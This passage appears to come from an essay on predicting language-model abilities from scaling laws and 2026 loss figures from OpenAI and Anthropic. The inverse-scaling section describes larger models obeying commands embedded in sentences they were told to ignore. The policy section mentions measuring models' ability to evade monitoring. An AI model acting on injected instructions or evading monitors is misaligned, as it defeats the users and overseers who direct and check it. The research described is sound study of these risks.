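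The S-curve is also hard to fit when every small model scores near zero, because many curves pass close to those scores. Van Adrichem and colleagues used the Delphi models to test the two-step method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When they fitted both steps to only the smaller models, the forecast stayed near zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 percentage points, depending on how many models they included. They then added eleven stronger models from outside the series to the second step. This solved the problem of fitting the S-curve, but the largest Delphi model was close to the steepest part of the curve, so small errors in the estimated loss produced large errors in the predicted score.

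In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the idea of pooling different developers' models. They fit trends across many model families and measure scale by scores on standard benchmarks instead of compute. But a company about to train the world's strongest model has no stronger models to add to the pool.

### How often the trend holds

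In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier team's published results on 46 tasks. They checked whether each task followed the usual kind of formula, in which the score improves linearly with a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 (39%) did, and the other 28 fell into five groups.

| Pattern | What happens to the score as loss falls |
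|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction at least once |
| Noisy | It improves, but with large fluctuations |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relationship to loss |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, then rises steeply along an S-curve |

The 39% is only the share of tasks that fit one common type of formula, and some of the others may still be predictable. For instance, a forecaster may be able to extend an S-curve if the scores of some small models have already begun to rise.

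Forecasters also have to choose which text to measure loss on, and this choice can reverse a result. Lourie and colleagues used CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, to compare models trained on two public collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on text from C4, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss, but when they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored higher. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons. The result probably reversed because training on more code lowers a model's loss on code without making it better at conversation.

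Whether scores follow a trend also depends on how researchers build and test their models. Two teams trained models on the C4 dataset and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, but their models differed in design and one team offered fewer answer options. That team's scores changed direction as loss fell, while the other team's followed a clean trend. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

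Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. Neural networks were notoriously difficult to train until researchers learned how to design and adjust them, and forecasts of task scores may become more reliable in the same way.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

The inverse pattern is the most awkward for anyone who expects lower loss to bring more ability. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a public contest they ran to find examples. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11, after testing them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that had used between 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs. The tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. The researchers suggest four causes:

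- **Memorized text outweighs the instructions.** One task asked for a quotation ending in "heavy" that began "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to choose "fonder".
- **Models imitate mistakes in their training text.** On one kind of logical argument that people often get wrong, small models scored near 100% and larger ones near 0%. The right answer was always "yes", so the small models may have had a bias towards "yes" and no grasp of the logic.
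- **An easier task resembles the real one.** When a question asked what a beagle is *not*, larger models tended to choose "dog".
- **The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.** Hindsight Neglect, the betting task that GPT-4 unexpectedly did well on, belongs here.

The beagle question also shows how such a trend can reverse. A small model can't handle the format and answers more or less at random. A larger one answers as if the "not" were missing, so it does worse than chance. An even larger one may take the "not" into account and get the answer right. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks improved again in sufficiently large models.

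Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. One of the winning tasks told models to repeat or capitalize sentences and to ignore any commands inside them. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ FLOPs and then declined, so a forecast that extended the early trend would have got the direction wrong. The decline probably occurred because larger models were better at following instructions, including those they were supposed to ignore.

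The contest can't show how common inverse scaling is, because entrants were looking for tasks that showed it. Not all the trends reverse with scale. On the quotation task, for example, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Rylan Schaeffer, who led the 2023 work on sudden jumps and scoring, later looked for where a predictable loss turns into an unpredictable score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced how multiple-choice accuracy is calculated for five model families on twelve benchmarks.

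A language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation of a question. The testing program keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. It then marks the model correct if the right option has the highest probability. Accuracy therefore depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as that of the right one, as in this invented case:

| Model | Right option | Three wrong options | Result |
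|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.35 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 | Correct |
| Larger | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | Wrong |

The larger model gives the right option more probability but gets the question wrong, because one of the wrong options has gained even more.

The researchers measured how closely each question's result tracked training compute, on a scale where 1 means the two always rise together. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, about 90% of questions scored above 0.75 when the result was the probability of the right answer among all possible text. When they rescaled that probability to count only the listed options, about 40% did, and scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the figure again. The Brier score, which had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 work, did not restore predictability.

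Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these changes in the wrong options don't cancel out over many questions. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the mark changes only if one of them was nearly as probable as the right answer. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. These probabilities tend to rise with the probability of the right answer, but for any given value of it they vary by several orders of magnitude.

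### Fitting scores directly to compute

A group at Apple got much better results by leaving out the intermediate step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit accuracy to compute with one formula:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Q is adjusted so that guessing scores zero.

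This simple formula can produce an S-curve. Suppose a model scores 30% and one with ten times the compute scores 50%. The value of −ln Q falls from 1.20 to 0.69, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.58. Extending the calculation in both directions gives:

| Compute relative to the first model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 3% |
| 1/10 | 12% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 79% |

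Someone who saw only the 3% might have called the later scores a jump, though all six lie on one smooth curve.

The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the constants to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and forecast the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was about 2 percentage points, with errors on individual benchmarks ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K. The two-step method's errors on the same data were about three times as large.

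The direct forecasts missed by only 0.7 points on ARC Challenge, where Schaeffer and colleagues had found results on individual questions erratic. A benchmark's total score can evidently be much steadier than the results on its questions, at least once models score well above chance.

Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing from their fit. They found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed from task to task. They also kept the training recipe and data fixed. Models trained on C4 alone improved predictably on general questions but stayed at chance on mathematics and code. A factor of 6.7 is also small compared with the thousandfold extrapolation that OpenAI made for GPT-4's coding scores.

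### Moving the threshold with finetuning

When small models score no better than chance on a task, a forecaster can try to make it easier for them. Snell, Wallace and colleagues did this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) by finetuning models, which means training them further on examples of the task. They found that finetuned models began to improve at a higher loss, and so earlier in pretraining, than models given only a few examples in the prompt. Improvement began even earlier when they finetuned on more examples.

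They describe performance with a line that is flat and then bends upward:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the slope after the bend and E is the loss at which the bend occurs. They finetuned weak models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted the movement of the bend with

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + c

where k, α and c are constants. To forecast the bend for an ordinary model, they set D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

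The researchers tested the formula on the OpenLLaMA models. They fitted it to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, nearly all of which scored at chance, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, they located the bend to within 0.1 units of loss. This is a fairly loose standard, because with DeepMind's constants, a tenfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's size lowers the loss by only 0.07. However, many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1.

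Snell and colleagues also measured how far ahead their method could predict an ability. It worked with models that used 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on a grammar test and 1.9 times less on common-sense questions. They acknowledge that this falls far short of OpenAI's thousandfold forecast. But that forecast used small models that could already solve some of the problems, unlike the models in this study.

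Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, almost never solved the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The researchers predicted that a larger LLaMA 2 would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this prediction because no LLaMA 2 model that large exists.

### The best score a given budget can buy

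These forecasts concern models that share a training recipe. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and the best available later training. They collected results for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve that should lie above the scores of 98% of models at each level of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, for example, the curve was at 83% for an instruction-following test and 54% for the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark.

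They then fitted the boundary to one period's models and checked it on models from the next few months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A flat line that ignored compute did only somewhat worse, missing the intended share by an average of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The researchers checked only levels of compute that the earlier models had covered, so they tested how well the boundary holds over time, not how well it extends to larger models.

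Mathematics was the main exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hard mathematics problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, it rose from 15% to 52%. Developers had found better ways to train models of the same size, so a forecaster who knew the size of a future model could still have been wrong by 90 points on mathematics.

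### Giving small models part of the solution

The most successful method so far for tasks that small models can't do is to give them hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues turn a benchmark into a series of easier versions, each with a hint level H. At H = 0 the model takes the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation** puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. At H = 0.5 the model sees the first half.
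- **Masking** shows the whole solution but hides a random share of its words. At H = 0.5 it hides half of them.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger "teacher" model influence each token. The program takes the teacher's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities), multiplies them by H and adds them to the small model's own.

The researchers removed the final answer from the solutions used for truncation and masking, so that models couldn't simply copy it.

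Without hints, Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs got between 0.5% and 2% of the GSM8K problems right. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scored above 7%. Scores rose smoothly with the hint level, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. More help had much the same effect as more compute, which suggested a single formula for both:

accuracy = max(F, l + (u − l) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

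- C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so it rises by 1 when compute increases tenfold.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the S-curve.
- F is a floor for models that can't do the task.
- l and u are the bottom and top of the S-curve.
- β₁ and β₂ set how much compute and hints help, and β₃ sets where the curve starts to rise.

The ratio of β₂ to β₁ converts a change in H into an equivalent change in compute. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 4, raising H by 0.5 would help as much as ten times the compute. A forecaster tests the small models at many hint levels and fits the six constants to all the scores at once. The forecaster then sets C to the large model's compute and H to 0 to predict its score without hints.

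In the main test, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the worked solution in its prompt. The forecast used only Delphi models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs and came within 3 percentage points of the 10²³ FLOP model's actual accuracy of 25.9%. The standard method, which fits an S-curve to the unhinted scores, missed by 13 points. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs, a tenth of the target's compute, reduced its error only to 12 points.

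Chance differences between training runs also affect forecast accuracy. Forecasts from nine different sets of smaller models had an average error of 3.3 points when they used all the models at each size, but 10.2 points when they used only one.

Truncation and masking need no teacher, so the researchers also tried them on families of finished models such as Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. They averaged the two methods' forecasts. On Delphi, long-range forecasts were too low with masking alone and too high with truncation alone. Across the families and three benchmarks (GSM8K, a mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam), the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method.

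Part of that improvement reflects how badly the standard method can fail. It used the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to forecast a score close to 100% for a model that got 12%, so a guess of zero would have been much closer. The hinted forecast missed by only 3 points. But the researchers tested these forecasts against results they had held back, rather than registering the forecasts before anyone trained the large model. Delphi is also the only model family built as a series with a single recipe, and its largest model scored only about 26%.

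A hint is useful for forecasting only if it brings out differences between models that all score zero without it. Suppose the testing program supplied the right answer 30% of the time. Two models that never solve a problem on their own would both score 30%, even if one were much closer to succeeding. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that such hints add nothing to a forecast. Partial solutions are useful hints because a better model can do more with the same help.

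### Abilities without a test

All these methods need an existing benchmark. Finetuning also requires a few hundred solved examples, and hinting requires either a correct worked solution to each problem or a stronger teacher model. Leading developers often lack such a teacher. When van Adrichem and colleagues instead used a large model from the same family, with the solution in its prompt, the forecasts were poor.

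Worked solutions are also becoming harder to supply. The researchers expect that as models improve, people will struggle to write tests that are still difficult but come with verified solutions a reader can follow. An unsolved research problem has no known solution that could be partly revealed.

They suggest extending hints to tasks in which a model acts over many steps, by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it. A safety team could use this to estimate when larger models will manage a particular kind of cyberattack, but it would first need to think of the attack and have a successful example. OpenAI could not have used any of these methods to predict what *AI Dungeon* players would get GPT-3 to do, because nobody had a test for it.

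## Whether the loss trend stayed predictable: the figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Every successful loss forecast described so far kept the training recipe and the test text fixed. Leading companies change their recipes all the time, and until late 2026 outsiders could rarely see how those changes affected loss from one model to the next. OpenAI then published its record since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic replied twelve days later with figures going back to its first Claude model in 2023.

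### OpenAI's thirteen base models

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published 13 log-perplexity scores, all measured on one fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of the training data. The first figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which lists the main claims of Pachocki's essay. The figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Anthropic's reply.

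| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki forecasts that something important will happen at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't identify the capabilities he expects. Ganguli and colleagues described this combination of general predictability and specific surprise in 2022.

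Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the graph's vertical axis (quoted by Mowshowitz). The remark is a little unfair to outsiders, who could not have made a prediction in those units because they had never seen OpenAI's scores. It applies better to OpenAI's own researchers, who had the scores.

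The model that reached a loss of 0.76 also benefited from years of progress in reinforcement learning, so we can't conclude that models become good at mathematics at that loss. A base model with the same loss and only the later training methods of 2023 might have achieved much less.

Cotra, Denain and their co-author Tom Cunningham fitted a trend that leaves out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. In their fit, the loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss about as much as five years at the old rate.

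OpenAI would take about two and a half to three and a half years to get from a loss of 0.76 to the range that Pachocki singled out at the old rate, but only about five or six months at the new one. Two forecasters could therefore agree about what a model with a loss of 0.70 will be able to do and still disagree by years about when it will exist.

The record is less even than the straight lines suggest. Most of the fall in loss before 2026 came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Over the next 14 months, up to GPT-4o, loss fell by less than 0.01. GPT-4.5 then did noticeably better, but by Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, GPT-5.2 was back near GPT-4's level, and steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. Even GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. So some of the fall in 2026 brought OpenAI's main models to a level the company had already reached with a larger model in early 2025.

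### Compute and calendar time

A scaling law relates loss to compute. To convert it into a graph of loss by date, like OpenAI's, a forecaster has to know how quickly a company will increase its training compute and improve its methods.

Researchers often combine the two into "effective compute", which is C × A. C is the compute that the company uses. A measures algorithmic progress: if today's methods need a third of the compute that an earlier method needed for the same result, A is 3. Suppose that over some range each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by d, and that C and A grow by factors of g_C and g_A each year. Then

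fall in loss per year = d × log₁₀(g_C × g_A)

If d is 0.05, compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows 2.5-fold (all invented figures), then effective compute grows tenfold a year and loss falls by 0.05 a year. If the company then stops increasing its compute, loss falls by only 0.02 a year. The relationship between loss and effective compute hasn't changed, but a forecast that extends the earlier yearly trend would overestimate the fall in loss.

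Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many used far less and that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes McCandlish as saying that these included models that advanced the frontier.

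Someone who judged Anthropic's progress by the size of its training runs would therefore have missed much of it. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company needs it for the experiments that lead to better methods as well as for the final training run.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about sixfold a year. An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) implies a much lower rate. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOPs per model.

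Loss was not a fair way to compare the models, because a model tends to be better at predicting text that resembles its training data, so the comparison used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Better data had reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold over six years, or just under twofold a year.

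In this experiment, most of the improvement came from data, which a scaling law takes as given. Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous choices about data, such as how much code to include.

The gap between twofold and sixfold has several possible causes. Patel and Han studied only public methods and only pretraining, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would be ten million times larger than theirs. Some methods also help only at large scale. Suppose the loss above its floor is proportional to C^−0.15 under an old method and C^−0.18 under a new one, where C is compute, and that the two methods do equally well at 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The old method would need the following multiples of the new method's compute to match it.

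| Compute used by the new method (FLOPs) | Extra compute the old method would need |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | None |
| 10²² | 4 times |
| 10²⁵ | 16 times |

An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOPs would show no benefit from the new method. DeepMind's 2022 correction was similar, since its advice on dividing compute between parameters and data differed more from the earlier advice at larger budgets. Developers can detect such a method in advance by testing it at several small sizes and comparing the slopes, but a slight error in a slope causes a larger error in the prediction the further they extrapolate.

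The trend by date broke in the 2026 figures, but nothing in them shows that a scaling law failed. OpenAI may have accurately predicted the loss of every one of these models from smaller runs, as it did for GPT-4. Kaplan writes that loss remains useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

The formula for the yearly fall suggests that the break was more than a moderate speedup of a steady process. If d stays the same, loss can fall seven times faster only if the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in effective compute becomes seven times larger. A company whose effective compute had been doubling every year would need it to grow 128-fold (2⁷), and one used to tenfold growth would need ten-million-fold growth. Two explanations are much more plausible, and both may be true: pretraining advanced unusually slowly before 2026, or 2026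 brought a one-off jump.

Toby Ord objected that OpenAI's graph might exaggerate the general improvement, because the company tests its models on code and developers have emphasised code more in recent training. Ivanov checked whether the type of text matters, using models with public parameters. Scores on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection correlated strongly, and his estimate of how much models improve at a fixed perplexity hardly changed with the choice of text. This makes Ord's objection less worrying, but it doesn't rule out something peculiar to OpenAI's models or to its sample of code, which the company admits is small.

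Mowshowitz raises another possible problem. GPT-4o used a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) with about twice as many entries as the one for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 900 under the new one, and a model's losses on it add up to 910 either way. The average loss per token is 0.91 with the old tokenizer and 1.01 with the new one, although the model predicts the passage equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o looks worse than it should and the early trend looks too flat. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so this can't explain why the scores dropped in 2026.

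A larger training run could explain the drop, since more compute lowers loss. OpenAI got well below its main trend with GPT-4.5, a bigger model. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help test this explanation. Extra compute would be enough to explain the drop if the 2026 models lay on a curve fitted to the older ones, but if they lay well below it, OpenAI must also have found better methods or data.

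A LessWrong user called gw has suggested that OpenAI's models incorporated about two years' worth of research at once. This fits the long period in which the base models hardly improved while reinforcement learning received most of the attention. Researchers may have kept finding better pretraining methods that the company did not use until it trained a new generation of base models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same mechanism, warning that a company forbidden to train stronger base models would accumulate unused improvements and could catch up very quickly if the ban ended.

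OpenAI's models now help with its research, which could speed up algorithmic progress. But if AI doubled the pace of research, it would only double the contribution of algorithmic progress to the yearly fall in loss, so it could not explain a sevenfold change by itself. AI assistance may become more important later. Pachocki thinks 2027 could bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the recent one in mathematics. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to these advances.

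Delayed research combined with larger runs seems the most likely explanation, because it accounts for both the flat years and the sudden fall. If it is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of delayed research, whereas if AI assistance is the main cause, the fast rate should continue or increase. The nine months after the break are too short a period to show which is happening. If the backlog explanation is right, the change surprised outsiders much more than it surprised OpenAI, whose researchers would have known which improvements were waiting to be used.

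### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. He also set loss beside AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the two often disagree. oaoage gives these examples:

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
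| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, write out long chains of working before they answer. Between GPT-4o and o3, loss barely changed but the index rose by 22 points. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, loss fell fourteen times as much but the index rose by only 10 points. Someone who ranked these models by loss alone would have put GPT-4.5 first, although it scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

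Lorica attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. A base model imitates all sorts of text, including careless and mistaken solutions, so it might fail at a hard problem most of the time even though it already has much of the necessary knowledge. To use invented figures, reinforcement learning might raise its success rate from 5% to 60%. The base model's loss does not reflect this gain.

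Written reasoning adds to the difference. In a loss test, a model must give a probability for the next token immediately, whereas when solving a problem it can try an approach, check the result and start again. Pachocki acknowledges that this kind of reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, even though it can greatly improve the answer.

Pretraining still matters. Reinforcement learning can reward only the successes a model produces, so a better base model gives it more to work with. Larsen and colleagues are unsure how much further developers could go without better base models. They think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers.

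Ivanov's estimate is the best available measure of how much the average pair of models differs in this way. He used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and corrected for their different tokenizers. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models. Perplexity and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, so loss predicts capability well when the release date is also known, at least for downloadable models. The release date partly reflects progress in later training, which a formula for pretraining loss cannot capture.

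### Faster progress at Anthropic

On 5 November, before OpenAI or Anthropic published its losses, METR released an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its main finding, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the more exact figure of 1.9 times for Anthropic's AECI scores.

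METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, though EconoTimes notes that METR had no decisive evidence for this. METR ruled out one other explanation, that Anthropic had started increasing its training compute faster than before. It also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted some of the material. One redaction affects the main conclusion. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a page of comments on LessWrong, quotes an Anthropic researcher whose preferred explanation appears in the report only as a "[redacted non-AI factor]". Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor.

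The shape of the acceleration is uncertain too. dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump with Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matched the scores quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this version combines a jump with a steeper slope. A forecaster needs to know how much of the gain is a jump, because only the steeper slope keeps adding extra points every year. dprkay also notes that the error bars are very wide, so some of the pattern may be noise.

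The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raises a stronger challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress on the ordinary Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't double in speed until late 2025. Each company's scores followed a fairly straight line before and after the change. The two companies may therefore have received the same boost from reinforcement learning at different times.

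Few people credited AI research assistants with the 2024 acceleration, because the AI agents of that time were not good enough. If the 2025 change at Anthropic has the same cause as the 2024 change at OpenAI, it is weak evidence that AI is speeding up research. A single boost from reinforcement learning would leave progress faster but steady, while AI that speeds up the creation of better AI could make progress keep accelerating. Outsiders can't confidently choose between these explanations from the redacted report, and both could be partly right.

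The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic also differs from OpenAI's because it is in benchmark scores rather than loss. At OpenAI, loss broke from its trend in 2026, but capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that three METR researchers suggested a reason for this mismatch in a research note of 5 December. Models differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens, which could allow loss and index scores to follow different paths. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and METR says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its usual reports.

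In Anthropic's newest figures, loss and general capability improved together. 机器之心 reports that the company included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on general capability. Claude Fable 5.2 was the strongest model Anthropic had released.

### Limits based on loss

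Pachocki published the figures to support a policy. He wants AI companies to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He doesn't propose a level or a start date for the first limit (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Sam Altman supported the idea the same day.

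Loss is useful for this purpose because it is a single number that has kept falling while models outgrew one benchmark after another. It also reflects better methods, which a limit on compute does not account for. A company that became ten times more efficient could train a much stronger model without exceeding a compute limit, but the model's lower loss would still count under a limit on loss.

Kaplan agrees that companies should share such measurements, but he sees three drawbacks in a limit on loss:

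- It would not cover gains from reinforcement learning.
- A company could change the number by altering how it trains or tests its models.
- A limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than pretraining.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of the second problem. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. They still think a limit on loss would be better than none, despite this difficulty and the risk that unused improvements would build up.

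Ivanov estimates that such a limit would roughly halve the rate of progress if models kept improving at a fixed perplexity as downloadable ones have. But the estimate comes from a period when companies were free to improve their base models, and a limit would give them a reason to put even more effort into everything else.

The problem Yudkowsky pointed out is harder for auditors to fix. A limit is supposed to stop companies before their models acquire some dangerous ability, but nobody knows at what loss that ability appears. Pachocki himself lists two related problems: loss is only distantly related to tests of particular dangers, and nobody knows how low it can go. If companies set the limit at 0.70 and the ability appears at 0.72, models will acquire it before they reach the limit. Later training could also bring out the ability in a base model that had passed the loss test a year earlier.

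Kaplan would therefore combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the dangers that a limit is meant to prevent. They would also reflect gains from reinforcement learning. But developers would have to test each finished model, so they would learn of a new ability only after training a model that had it.

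## Which abilities developers failed to foresee, from GPT-3 to 2026

Since at least GPT-3, developers have discovered some of their models' abilities only during or after training, and others only after release. Some of these cases are much better evidence than others that AI surprises its creators. The best evidence is a written expectation that turned out wrong, especially the developers' own. It also matters whether a new model gained the ability or someone discovered that an existing model already had it.

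### What OpenAI and its users found in GPT-3

Dario Amodei worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes a press report of a conference talk in which Amodei recalled that OpenAI found unanticipated abilities while training GPT-3, such as speaking Italian and writing Python. After the release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that a company has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of the things a model can do.

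The Python discovery came during training, so the ability was new and it surprised the model's creators. The JavaScript skill was already in the released model, and a tester at OpenAI would probably have found it by asking for a web page. Neither ability is very mysterious in hindsight, because GPT-3 learned to predict text from the web, which contains plenty of Italian and code.

Amodei's account is second-hand and includes no prediction from before training. "Unanticipated" could mean that researchers had considered programming and ruled it out, or that the question had never come up. The second seems more likely. Amodei's main worry was that a company could build a model that is very good at cyberattacks without knowing it, and that worry is just as serious if the question had never come up.

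Matuschak's other example is step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers discovered well after OpenAI had built GPT-3. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If a user asks for only the answer to 17 × 24, the model has to arrive at the first digit of 408 immediately. If the user asks for the working, the model can write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. Each intermediate result becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token, so no single step is hard.

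Tests in which GPT-3 gave only answers, without showing its working, had therefore underestimated what it could do. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 later wrote out their working as a standard part of answering.

### Elicitation

Researchers use the word "elicitation" for getting a model to do as well as it can, through better prompts, worked examples, software tools, more time or further training. (Further training blurs the line, since it can teach a skill as well as uncover one.) If M is the set of methods that people have tried on a task, then

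best known score = the highest score that any method in M achieves

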